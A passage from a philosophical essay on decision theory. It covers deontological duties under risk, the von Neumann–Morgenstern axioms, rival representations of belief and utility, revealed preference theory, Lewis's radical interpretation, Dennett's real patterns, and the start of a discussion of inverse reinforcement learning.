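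Tarsney applies this to a case much like Nora's. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any afternoon at the beach, and breaking one is worse than any wasted afternoon. If the probability that Nora promised is exactly 1/2, her chances of doing at least as well as each possible result are:

| Option | A broken promise | An afternoon kept free for nothing | An afternoon at the beach, with no promise made | A kept promise |
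|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the afternoon free | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Go to the beach | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If the probability that Nora made a promise is above 0.5, keeping the afternoon free dominates going to the beach, so she must not go. If the probability is 0.49, neither option dominates, because going gives her a 0.51 chance of a result at least as good as being at the beach with no promise to keep, and staying home gives her a 0.49 chance. The threshold falls to 0.4 if there is also a 1/3 chance of rain that would make the beach worse than staying home. The argument uses only the order of the results, so nobody has to choose the threshold, and it makes no difference whether the value of a promise is infinite or merely large.

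A threshold of 0.5 seems far too permissive for serious wrongs. As Tarsney notes, a judge should not feel free to sentence someone who has a 0.49 probability of being innocent. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement, and deontologists can add stricter ones. But if they make the limit depend on both the probability and the seriousness of the wrong, Tarsney thinks this will push them back towards weighing values by probabilities.

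Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should reject this weighing altogether. He holds that people who can't know whether they are able to do a certain act have essentially different actions available to them than people who can know. If we know that a skier is a murderer, we can choose to shoot a murderer, but if we don't know, we can only choose to shoot someone who may be one. A duty that applies to one of these actions need not apply to the other in proportion to the probability that the skier is a murderer. This explains why deontologists have to think about risky acts separately, but it gives them no general way to tell which risks are too great.

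Barrington's own proposal, filtered maximisation, still multiplies values by probabilities, but does so twice. The agent first excludes any act whose expected duty value falls below a minimum, then chooses the remaining act with the greatest expected value overall, counting both duties and benefits. Suppose killing one person has a duty value of −10 million and the minimum is −1,000. Gary may not take more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing someone, however much he would gain. His own car, with its one-in-a-million risk, has an expected duty value of −10, so he may drive it if getting to work is worth more than 10. He will prefer the self-driving car if it is safer, and he may not use the car wired to the nuclear weapons.

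The filter gives sensible answers in all these cases. Several duties can also be ranked by applying one filter after another, with the most important duty first. In the charity case, Gary saves the extra life because the value of lives no longer needs a cap. But the filter has a version of the skier problem. Each drive to work passes with an expected duty value of −10, while a plan to drive on 101 days has −1,010 and fails. Lee-Stronach proves that, if separability holds, this kind of inconsistency arises for any theory that absolutely forbids some acts because of their own risks, regardless of the alternatives, and permits others that carry some risk. Barrington also leaves open what Gary should do if every available act fails the filter.

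### Which axioms do these agents break?

If killing an innocent person counts as the same outcome whatever its probability, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines which of these agents an ordinary utility function can describe. The table applies to agents that evaluate one choice at a time.

| Agent | Axioms broken |
|---|---|
| Gives killing infinite disvalue | Continuity and Independence |
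| Gives duty strict priority | Continuity |
| Uses a risk threshold or a filter | Continuity and Independence |
| Rejects dominated options and has no other preferences | Completeness and Continuity |
| Puts a cap on the value of benefits | None |

Continuity requires some gamble between killing someone and getting to work to be exactly as good as staying at home. Suppose Gary gives duty strict priority and staying at home carries no risk of killing anyone. Driving is then better than staying if it carries no risk and worse if it carries any, so no level of risk makes him indifferent. Giving killing infinite disvalue violates Continuity in the same way. It also violates Independence, because Gary prefers a free coffee to nothing but becomes indifferent between them when we add the same small chance of killing someone to both.

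Agents with thresholds break Independence in a different way. If a skier is guilty with probability 0.92 and the agent's threshold for shooting is 0.95, the agent prefers sparing the skier to shooting. Now suppose a machine would toss a coin and fire only if it lands heads. Using it lowers the probability of killing an innocent person from 0.08 to 0.04, which is acceptable, and gives an even chance of saving ten people, so the agent prefers it to sparing the skier. This violates Independence, because the machine only mixes shooting with sparing. Filtered maximisation has the same result. A drive with a 1 in 5,000 risk of killing someone has an expected duty value of −2,000 and fails the filter, but Gary may let a coin decide whether a self-driving car takes him, because this halves the risk.

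Barrington agrees that filtered maximisation breaks Independence but thinks that it satisfies Continuity, because the agent accepts some risks and not others. But accepting some risks and not others is not enough for the theorem as stated here. If getting to work is worth 5,000, Gary prefers driving to staying at home when the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, but prefers staying at home when the risk is any greater. His preference flips without passing through indifference, and no ordinary utility function can reproduce this jump.

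An agent who only rejects dominated options has no preference between a small risk of killing someone and a dull but safe afternoon, because neither dominates the other. This violates Completeness, and it also violates Continuity because lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. But such an agent could adopt further preferences that an ordinary utility function describes, because expected utility maximisers who assign higher utilities to better results also never choose dominated options.

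The axioms don't apply to Tenenbaum's deontologist until we decide what the outcomes are. If shooting a murderer and shooting a possible murderer are different actions with different values, a theorist can include the risk in the description of each outcome. Killing an innocent skier after taking a 0.08 risk then becomes a different outcome from killing one after taking a 0.04 risk. With enough such distinctions, every agent in the table maximises expected utility. Lee-Stronach warns that drawing distinctions this way makes the model trivial, because it becomes hard to say in a principled way whether anyone ever violates a duty. As with regret in the Allais choices, we can't measure the new utilities by offering lotteries. Nobody can offer an even chance of killing an innocent person after taking a 0.08 risk, because the risk would then be at least 0.5.

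By contrast, we can measure the utilities of an agent who puts a cap on benefits. If it accepts risks of killing someone up to 1 in 11 for the greatest possible benefits, then killing is worth −1,000 on a scale where those benefits are worth 100 and doing nothing is worth 0. A smaller benefit is worth 50 if the agent likes it exactly as much as an even chance of the greatest benefits or nothing. The agent should then accept a risk of killing someone of up to 50/1,050, or 1 in 21, to obtain it. An agent that refused a risk of 1 in 30, or accepted one of 1 in 15, would not have this utility function.

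## If a utility function fits an agent's choices, does the agent have those utilities?

An agent that caps the value of benefits satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and we could measure its utilities by offering it gambles. But the theorem shows only that we can represent such an agent as maximising expected utility. As Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Rejecting Representationalism*, we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, and it doesn't follow that the machine is one. Anyone who says that the agent really has these utilities needs a further argument, and must also explain why this representation is the right one when others fit the same preferences equally well.

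### Zynda's rival numbers

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave the best-known example of a rival representation in 2000. It concerns degrees of belief, which measure how confident an agent is that something will happen. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and has a degree of belief p(E) in each event E. Zynda replaces these numbers with

b(E) = 9·p(E) + 1,

which runs from 1 for what the agent considers impossible to 10 for what it considers certain. These are not probabilities, so Zynda also changes the rule for combining them with utilities. If an act yields an outcome of utility u when E happens, E contributes

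b(E)·u − u

to the value of the act. This is (9·p(E) + 1)·u − u, or 9·p(E)·u. The value of every act is therefore nine times its expected utility, and the agent ranks all acts exactly as before. Edward Elliott gives the formula and the proof in this form in *Realism and representations in decision theory*.

Consider again the traveller who can walk, with a utility of −1, or take a bus, with a utility of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If both kinds of traffic have a probability of 1/2, Zynda's number for each is 5.5. The bus is then worth

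(5.5 × 1 − 1) + (5.5 × (−2) + 2) = 4.5 − 9 = −4.5,

and walking is worth 2 × (5.5 × (−1) + 1) = −9. The traveller takes the bus on either account, and switches to walking at the same point:

| Probability of heavy traffic | Bus: expected utility | Walking: expected utility | Bus: Zynda's value | Walking: Zynda's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.5 | −1 | −4.5 | −9 |
| 2/3 | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
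| 4/5 | −1.4 | −1 | −12.6 | −9 |

The old rule, which multiplies beliefs by utilities and adds the results, would not work with the new numbers. When the probabilities are equal, the traveller's beliefs in light and in heavy traffic add up to 11, but the belief that traffic will be one or the other is only 10. The old rule would therefore make walking worth −11 if we considered the two kinds of traffic separately and −10 if we didn't. Subtracting the utility once for each event removes the discrepancy.

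We can change utilities in a similar way. In the holiday example, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff had utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok was three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Suppose we square the utilities, which gives 0, 9/16 and 1, and change the rule so that it averages the square roots of these new utilities. The preferences between lotteries stay the same, but the first step is now only 9/7 times the second. So the claim that preferences fix the ratios between such steps depends on assuming the expected utility rule.

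### Hájek's mirror argument

Alan Hájek used Zynda's example in 2008 to attack a standard argument for probabilism, the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The argument's first premise is that rational preferences satisfy certain axioms. Its second is a representation theorem, which proves that we can represent anyone with such preferences as maximising expected utility with degrees of belief that obey those laws. The conclusion is that rational agents actually have such degrees of belief.

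Hájek replied that every such theorem has a rival. Under the same axioms, we can represent the same agent as maximising Zynda's quantity with beliefs that are not probabilities. The rival theorem follows easily from the original, since we can take the original p, multiply it by nine and add one. An argument of the same form then leads to the conclusion that rational agents' beliefs are not probabilities. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the form of argument must be faulty.

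In Savage's theorem, p is the only probability function that fits the agent's preferences under the expected utility rule. But Zynda's b is equally unique among functions of its own kind under Zynda's rule, so uniqueness doesn't favor p over b.

### Can a theorem define utility?

A theorist could argue that an agent whose choices fit a utility function has those utilities, because utilities and degrees of belief simply are what the representation theorem assigns. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Meacham and Weisberg distinguish five versions of this idea and reject them all.

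The boldest version of the view holds that ordinary people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the resulting p and u describe what they actually believe and desire. Meacham and Weisberg object that ordinary behaviour often conflicts with this. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. In experiments, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably make choices like those Allais described, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that seem to violate Transitivity.

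A defender can reply that the shopper loves a bargain, or that a dieter who eats cake wanted it most at that moment. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that such a dieter prefers having the cake but would also prefer not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg think this reply makes utility uninteresting, because utility would have to include every impulse strong enough to produce an action, and would be only what remains of a preference after accounting for belief. We could no longer explain and criticise the lapse in the normal way, by saying that the dieter gave in to temptation and acted against their own interests.

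They also think it arbitrary to define beliefs and desires only by their connection to preference, since both are also connected to emotions, perception and memory. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room rather than brush one off their desk, because fear keeps them from acting on what they believe.

A more cautious theorist might say that people's preferences nearly satisfy the axioms and that the numbers are approximately right, as in the idealised models physicists use. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that psychologists have equally abstract theories that predict choices better, although they acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility. We also learn little from the approximation, because everyone already knew that people tend to stake more when they are more confident, and the more exact claim that the stake rises in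 proportion to confidence appears to be false.

Another way to avoid the experimental evidence is to claim only that p and u would describe people's beliefs and desires if their preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we have no evidence about what such people would be like. They compare the claim to saying that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. We might instead have those desires along with a very strong will, or feel friendship for every sentient being. There are likewise many ways to have orderly preferences. In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes is a perfect maximiser of expected utility. If he acquired the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but kept his own preferences, the theorem would still assign him the same p and u, which would now be wrong.

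A functionalist might doubt that this exchange is possible, because a desire for crime consists partly in being inclined towards crime. That seems a good reply to a complete separation of desires from preferences. But the cockroach example shows that the connection can fail in a particular case, so a functionalist can say at most that desires usually show up in preferences. That is too weak for a definition, which has to hold in every case.

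Two versions of the claim that an agent has utilities are not empirical. In the first, a theorist stipulates that "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns. But then people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and for those who satisfy them we have no reason to think the numbers measure what they want. In the second, a theorist describes outcomes so finely that everyone satisfies the axioms, but then Shah's twitching robot has utilities too.

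A theorist can also propose the stipulated notion as an improvement on the everyday one. Rudolf Carnap thought a replacement for a concept should be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. Meacham and Weisberg agree that the stipulated notion is simple and precise, but argue that it is neither fruitful nor similar enough, since it doesn't apply to people like us. It would also make the advice to maximise expected utility pointless, because everyone who had utilities would already be following it.

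They illustrate this last problem with Jones, who wants above all to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits a utility function on which whisky is bad. If rationality required only that his choices fit some utility function, Jones would have done nothing irrational. We can criticise him only if we know what he wants, and we can't learn that from the function that fits his choices.

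### Attempts to repair the argument

Thoma's *Decision Theory* suggests giving independent reasons for believing that agents maximise expected utility. If we already believed this, and also thought that preferences are closely related to desires, we would have good reason to identify the theorem's numbers with real beliefs and desires. Pettigrew offers one reason to think that agents maximise expected utility. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, the agent should be guided by its best estimate of how much utility an act will bring. That estimate is the act's expected utility, because for any other weighted sum there is an expected value that is certain to be closer to the truth. As Thoma recognises, this kind of argument must persuade us that ordinary agents do maximise expected utility, not just that they should.

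The philosopher David Christensen proposed a repair that concerns only beliefs. He agrees that we can't assume the theorem's numbers are an agent's actual degrees of belief, but thinks a rational agent's preferences must fit its beliefs. For example, if you are more confident of rain than of snow, you ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if it snows. Christensen argues that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, its degrees of belief can meet this requirement only if they are probabilities.

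Meacham and Weisberg reply that the requirement concerns only the order of the agent's beliefs, so any numbers in the same order will satisfy it. One of their examples is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which gives −1 to an impossible event, 0 to an event with a probability of 1/2 and 8 to one with a probability of 9/10. An agent with these degrees of belief would still prefer to stake its prizes on the same events.

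Zynda suggested that, to be consistent, someone who regards p and b as two descriptions of the same beliefs should count as real only what all such descriptions share. That appears to leave only the order of the agent's degrees of confidence. An agent could be more confident of rain than of snow, but there would be no fact about whether it was much more confident or only slightly more. Meacham and Weisberg think we need such facts. Deciding whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien takes no thought, but deciding between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little. The size of the difference in confidence would help to explain why the second decision takes longer.

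### When two descriptions say the same thing

Elliott thinks that we can accept Zynda's numbers as an alternative notation without giving up facts about how much more confident an agent is. We can do the same with lengths. If we join a plank of 2 metres to one of 3 metres, the result is 5 metres long. If we multiplied every length in metres by nine and added one, the planks would measure 19 and 28, and the result would measure 46. The rule for joined planks would then be to add the numbers and subtract 1. Simple addition works only on the ordinary scale, but both rules express the same fact about lengths.

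*Realism and representations in decision theory* turns this into a test. In the simplest case, two theories with the same number of independent parts, such as beliefs and utilities, are notations for one psychology if they meet two conditions:

- Pointwise correspondence: for each part, there is a fixed formula that converts every number in one theory into the corresponding number in the other, and can be reversed.
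- Preference determination: any combination of beliefs and utilities in one theory yields the same preferences as the converted combination in the other.

The preferences must match for every combination of beliefs and utilities because realists regard the two as separate causes of preference. If the traveller's beliefs about traffic changed but their utilities didn't, or the other way round, both theories should still imply the same choices as each other.

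Zynda's example passes because it replaces each degree of belief p with 9p + 1, leaves the utilities unchanged, and values each act at nine times its expected utility, whatever p and u are. So saying that the traveller has a belief of 5.5 in heavy traffic is just another way of saying that the traveller's degree of belief is 1/2.

This also gives Elliott a reply to Hájek. Hájek considered the objection that the two representations are not rivals, and answered that probabilism is defined by the usual axioms of probability, which Zynda's numbers violate. Elliott points out that the axioms apply to functions, and beliefs are not functions, just as planks are not numbers. Probabilism should mean that a probability function can accurately represent a rational agent's beliefs. That is compatible with another function representing them too, unless we assume that only one numerical representation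 can be correct.

Other rivals fail the test, and some of them differ in what the agent values. Suppose a second traveller, the optimist, has a degree of belief of only 0.2 in heavy traffic, but everything matters four times as much to the optimist when traffic is heavy. For the optimist, walking has a utility of −0.625 in light traffic and −2.5 in heavy traffic, while the bus has a utility of 0.625 in light traffic and −5 in heavy traffic. The optimist then values the bus at

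0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.5

and walking at 0.8 × (−0.625) + 0.2 × (−2.5) = −1, just like the original traveller. They would also agree about every other act whose results depend on the traffic, because the difference in their utilities always cancels out the difference in their beliefs.

The optimist's utilities are state-dependent, meaning that the same outcome has different utilities in different states of the world. No formula can convert the original traveller's utilities into the optimist's, since it would have to turn −1 into both −0.625 and −2.5. By Elliott's test, the two therefore have different minds.

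A third traveller might have a degree of belief of only 1/4 in light traffic and 1/4 in heavy traffic, but give the better outcome a weight of 1/2 because of their attitude to risk. Starting from −2 for the worse outcome, this traveller adds half of the 3 units they would gain in light traffic, so the bus is again worth −0.5. On the usual reading, this person also differs from the original traveller, whose attitude to risk has no separate effect. Elliott mentions another reading, on which the third traveller's beliefs and attitude to risk together describe in more detail what p represents. Even on that reading, 1/4 alone does not mean what 1/2 means in the original description.

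| Description | Belief in light traffic | Belief in heavy traffic | Utility of walking | Value of the bus | Value of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Zynda's numbers | 5.5 | 5.5 | −1 | −4.5 | −9 |
| Separate attitude to risk | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| The optimist | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.625 (light), −2.5 (heavy) | −0.5 | −1 |

We couldn't identify the optimist by watching how their choices change with new information either. Suppose both the optimist and the original traveller hear a traffic report that is twice as likely to be broadcast when traffic is heavy as when it is light. The original traveller's degree of belief in heavy traffic rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes walking and the bus equally good. The optimist's rises from 1/5 to only 1/3, but both options are then worth −1.25 to them, so they are indifferent too. Savage's theorem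 excludes the optimist by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption may be sensible for many people, but their choices alone don't support it.

### Starting from utilities

The difficulty arises because theorists start with preferences and try to derive utilities from them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, instead starts with beliefs and utilities and specifies which preferences they require.

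One old argument for maximising expected utility relies on the laws of large numbers. Over a long series of independent choices, the total utility an agent receives is very likely to be close to the total expected utility, so an agent that always maximises will probably do best. Easwaran finds this unconvincing. A good series can contain bad choices, so the merits of the series don't justify each choice in it. Nobody makes infinitely many choices, and in any finite series the maximiser may be unlucky. We would then need a principle for weighing a high probability of a good total against a small probability of a terrible one, which is very close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

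Easwaran instead begins with cases in which an agent clearly ought to prefer one act to another and adds cases in which it ought to be indifferent. If the agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C. For example, suppose ticket A gives 3 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while ticket C gives nothing on heads and 2 on tails, so neither is better in both cases. Now add ticket B, which gives 2 on heads and nothing on tails. A is better than B however the coin lands, and B offers the same prizes as C with the same probabilities. If the agent ought therefore to be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C.

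At each stage Easwaran proves that the new requirements are consistent with the earlier ones, whereas a representation theorem assumes consistent preferences from the start. With some natural assumptions, the resulting theory yields all the preferences that expected utility theory requires and some others. Some pairs of acts may remain unranked, and Easwaran leaves open whether a later extension should rank them.

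On this approach Jones clearly made a mistake, because he desired the whisky and failed to do what that desire required. But the approach doesn't help someone work out what Jones desires from watching him. Easwaran aims to explain why beliefs and utilities should guide preferences, not how to discover what an agent's beliefs and utilities are. He claims only that his alternative has several advantages over the orthodox view, not that he has a conclusive argument against it.

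### Doing without mental states

Defenders of revealed preference accept much of this criticism but deny that it matters for their purposes, because they never intended utilities to be mental states. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the programme to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices because utility seemed impossible to measure. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists now often select a family of utility functions, find the member that best fits observed choices, and use it to predict choices in situations they have not observed.

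A utility function used this way is a compact description, and according to Thoma a science of choice may need nothing more. She sees three advantages in treating the mind as a black box. Economics can keep a clear boundary with psychology and neuroscience, it needn't depend on doubtful theories about how people make decisions, and it can apply to agents who decide in very different ways. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma adds that a single utility function can make someone's preferences easier to understand by unifying them. The philosopher David Velleman thinks people have a reason to maximise expected utility because doing so makes them more intelligible to themselves and others.

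Critics answer that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what the agent believes. In an example of Thoma's that Beck discusses, Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An economist who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists have to consider mental states when they describe the options, for example by saying that Sam chose what seemed to be avocado. But it argues that "preference" can still refer to a pattern in choices between options described this way.

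The other common criticism is that a summary of Franz's choices can't explain why he makes them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the criticism assumes the wrong view of explanation. Showing that many separate facts fit one pattern can explain them, even without identifying a cause. For example, someone's lunch today is easier to understand once we know it is one of a hundred vegetarian lunches they have eaten, even if we don't know why they avoid meat.

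Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models don't resemble any mental states we know of. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her consistent preferences, an economist must distinguish coffee on a relaxed day from coffee before a meeting. But her desires are much simpler, since she just likes the taste of coffee and sometimes wants to calm her nerves. On Monday she need not have a view about what to drink before meetings. Thoma concludes that the detailed preferences in the model are neither everyday desires nor conclusions people normally reach before choosing.

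### Explaining choices by mental states

Dietrich and List argue that we should treat as real whatever our best scientific theories refer to, unless there is a special reason not to. Our best explanations of choice refer to beliefs and preferences, so we should take these to be real states of mind. Most of the evidence for them comes from behaviour, but it doesn't follow that they are nothing but behaviour.

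If Franz stops going to Starbucks after a colleague tells him that the office now has a coffee machine, we can explain both his old habit and his new one by the same desire for coffee and a change in his beliefs. A theorist who avoids mental states can also describe both habits, but has to mention what Franz thinks is available to connect them. It then seems arbitrary to allow Franz beliefs about coffee but no desire for it.

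Beck adds that Dietrich and List can have all three of Thoma's advantages. They are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. An economist can therefore attribute a preference to Franz without knowing anything about his brain processes. The same preference could result from different processes in different agents, and economics needn't become a branch of neuroscience. Psychologists and neuroscientists could still contribute evidence.

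The coffee drinker is a harder case for them. Beck thinks that Thoma's argument rests on mistaken assumptions about functional states, one of which may be that a preference must play the same role as an everyday desire. A functionalist could say that the woman's simpler desires give her a disposition to favour tea before meetings, and that this disposition helps cause her choice on Tuesday. Preferences would then still be mental states. But her utility for tea before a meeting would depend on how much she likes the taste of coffee, how much she wants to be calm, and how she expects each drink to affect her, so it would not represent something she values in itself.

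### What each side can say about values

An economist who uses utilities as a summary can truthfully say that −10 for Nora's own broken promises and −1 for everyone else's fit her choices so far. If the economist has good grounds for expecting her to keep choosing this way, the economist can also predict that she would break one promise to prevent eleven breaches by other people, though the prediction could be wrong. But the economist can't say that Nora cares ten times as much about her own promises as about other people's, or that she thinks of broken promises as losses at all, because the same choices fit the account with two duties and no total. The economist also can't say that Nora sometimes acts from what Sen called commitment.

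Someone who treats utilities as mental states can make all these claims about Nora, and can say that the dieter values losing weight even while eating the cake. But on this view, a good fit with an agent's choices is not enough evidence that the agent has those utilities. The original traveller and the optimist make the same choices, but if we asked them how likely heavy traffic was, the original traveller would say the chances were even and the optimist would say it was improbable. The optimist should also be more surprised to get stuck in a queue. Answers and surprise are not perfect evidence, since people can misreport their beliefs, but they are evidence of a difference that no choice between walking and the bus could reveal.

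An economist who restricts the evidence to choices can still accept that the travellers differ. As Beck notes, the summary reading is a claim about the word "preference" in economics, not about minds in general. The same economist can tell a waiter "I prefer red wine to white" and mean that they think the red is better.

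## What could make one utility function the agent's own

The original traveller and the optimist make the same choices however much they learn about the traffic. If they still have different minds, as Elliott's test implies, then something besides a commuter's choices must determine which of the two descriptions is true of that commuter. David Lewis thought the true description is, roughly, the one that makes the commuter's beliefs and desires most reasonable.

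### Charity towards Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The physical facts include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what the particles in his body are doing, and which of these things cause which others. Lewis asked how these facts determine the rest, and so what makes it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another. He was not proposing a practical method, since nobody could collect all these facts.

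Lewis's answer relies on common-sense principles about how people's beliefs, desires and behaviour fit together. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his act should have the greatest expected utility of those available to him. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what we think he ought to, given the life he has led. This allows for mistakes we might have made with his evidence and tastes we might have acquired with his upbringing, such as a liking for raw eel.

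The Rationalization Principle alone permits bizarre interpretations, and in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) Lewis gave a general recipe for constructing them. Suppose Karl gives money to a distant charity and will never find out what happens to it. In one possible world the charity uses the money to feed children, and in another it uses the money to poison them. Everything Karl ever sees and does is the same in both worlds. The recipe is to swap the probabilities and values of the two worlds:

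| What the charity does | Sensible probability | Sensible value | Perverse probability | Perverse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds children | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Poisons children | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 |

On the sensible interpretation, giving has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. On the perverse one, it is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If keeping the money is worth 0, Karl gives on both interpretations, but on the perverse one he gives because he thinks the charity poisons children. New evidence can't distinguish the two interpretations, because any evidence Karl could receive is compatible with both worlds or with neither.

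Asking Karl can't settle the matter either, because his answer is another act whose expected utility the swap leaves unchanged. If he says he hopes the children get a good meal, a defender of the perverse interpretation can reply that he is lying or that his words mean something else.

The principle of charity rules out this interpretation. Nothing in Karl's life has given him reason to think that the charity poisons children, and we can't see how someone with his upbringing would come to want children poisoned. This is only a presumption, and Karl could defeat it by, for example, sending money to known poisoners.

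### Natural properties

Lewis describes a basic desire that is strange but not wicked. Someone who has it wants a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks. A woman who knows she was born on a Tuesday would look after herself in the same way whether she had this desire or an ordinary desire for long life.

Lewis held that she has the ordinary desire because some properties are more natural than others, and a charitable interpretation favours the more natural ones. Things that share a natural property are alike in a way that things sharing an unnatural one need not be. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

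Lewis applied the same idea to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. "Quaddition" matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. A pupil who has only ever worked with small numbers could be adding or quadding. We can't settle which by saying that the pupil would add large numbers if asked, because the pupil might give up and complain that the homework was too hard. Lewis answers that adding is more natural than quadding, so the pupil intends to add unless something counts against it. Someone could still intend to quadd, for instance to tease philosophers.

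Naturalness also counts against many cheap representations. Dewey's function for an agent with no simple rule gives the highest utility to a long list of histories whose only common feature is that the agent would produce them. A desire to be in one of those histories would be extremely unnatural.

Lewis thought that having a desire consists partly in being assigned it by the best interpretation, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation the best. Naturalness therefore helps determine what people desire, as well as being a useful guide for interpreters. If he is right, we don't need evidence that people tend to want natural things, because a state would rarely count as a desire for something wildly unnatural.

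Philosophers disagree about this use of natural properties. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some have taken up the notion enthusiastically, while others think it has been very bad for metaphysics. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops versions of several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that don't use perfectly natural properties. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the orthodox reading is wrong about the role of naturalness in his theory of meaning.

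Another objection is that the principles may not exclude anything. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, if we adjust Karl's beliefs and desires to suit whatever he does, both principles are "trivially confirmed by any and all instances of Karl's behavior". This is a fair criticism of the Rationalization Principle on its own, as Karl's donation shows, but it is less convincing against Charity, because we decide what is reasonable to want without looking at what Karl does.

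But the standard is then our own. Lewis imagined a critic objecting that this is only our opinion, and asked whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. In Nora's case, a utilitarian may find it unreasonable to keep one promise when that means five others are broken, and so look for another explanation of her refusal. Lewis's allowance for upbringing makes this less likely. Even so, Charity does not help us choose between the three accounts of Nora's promises, because a reasonable person could hold any of them.

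Lewis accepted that some questions about desires have no definite answer, for instance when a compulsive thief's desires are so confused that no interpretation satisfies all the principles of interpretation. He did not accept that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically, since Karl, the person being interpreted, is not the only being of his kind.

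### Descriptions that save space

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to say what makes a pattern of beliefs and desires real without relying on natural properties. He proposes that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. He illustrates this with a picture made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots are followed by ten white ones, and so on. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the rule and then listing the few misprinted dots takes far fewer. As the number of misprints grows, so does the list of exceptions, until the rule saves nothing and there is no longer a pattern.

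Everyday talk of beliefs and desires passes this test easily. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck by assuming that they see it coming and don't want to be hurt. Without those assumptions, you would have to trace the light from the brick to their eyes and the signals from their eyes to their muscles.

Dennett gives a similar example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a single rule. In principle, a huge arrangement of these cells could work as a computer that plays chess. We could predict its moves by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but it would be much quicker to assume that it is trying to win and then look for a good move.

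The test excludes some of Dewey's functions. Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button 1,000 times at random. Dewey's function for this agent has to include the whole sequence, so it is no shorter than a list of the presses. If the agent instead always presses the button below a light, the function is short because the rule is simple. Adding that the agent gets a utility of 1 for following the rule only makes the description longer. So a compact description can show a pattern in the agent's behavior without showing that the agent wants anything.

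Dennett also did not think his test always identifies a single best description. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a compact account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The two accounts usually agree, but each sometimes predicts correctly where the other is wrong. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Each man treats his own failures as noise, and each does well in the long run. Dennett holds that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact determines which of them describes Ella's real beliefs. He rejects Davidson's comparison of such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, because the two scales never disagree about the temperature.

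### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to build systems that learn what people want by watching them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that an agent behaves optimally and asked which reward function it is maximising. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and the agent's utility is the sum of those scores over time.

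Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. Under such a function, the agent's action at every point leads to an expected total reward at least as high as any alternative would. A reward of zero for everything satisfies this condition, just as a constant utility function fits any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", but the observed behaviour does not rule them out.

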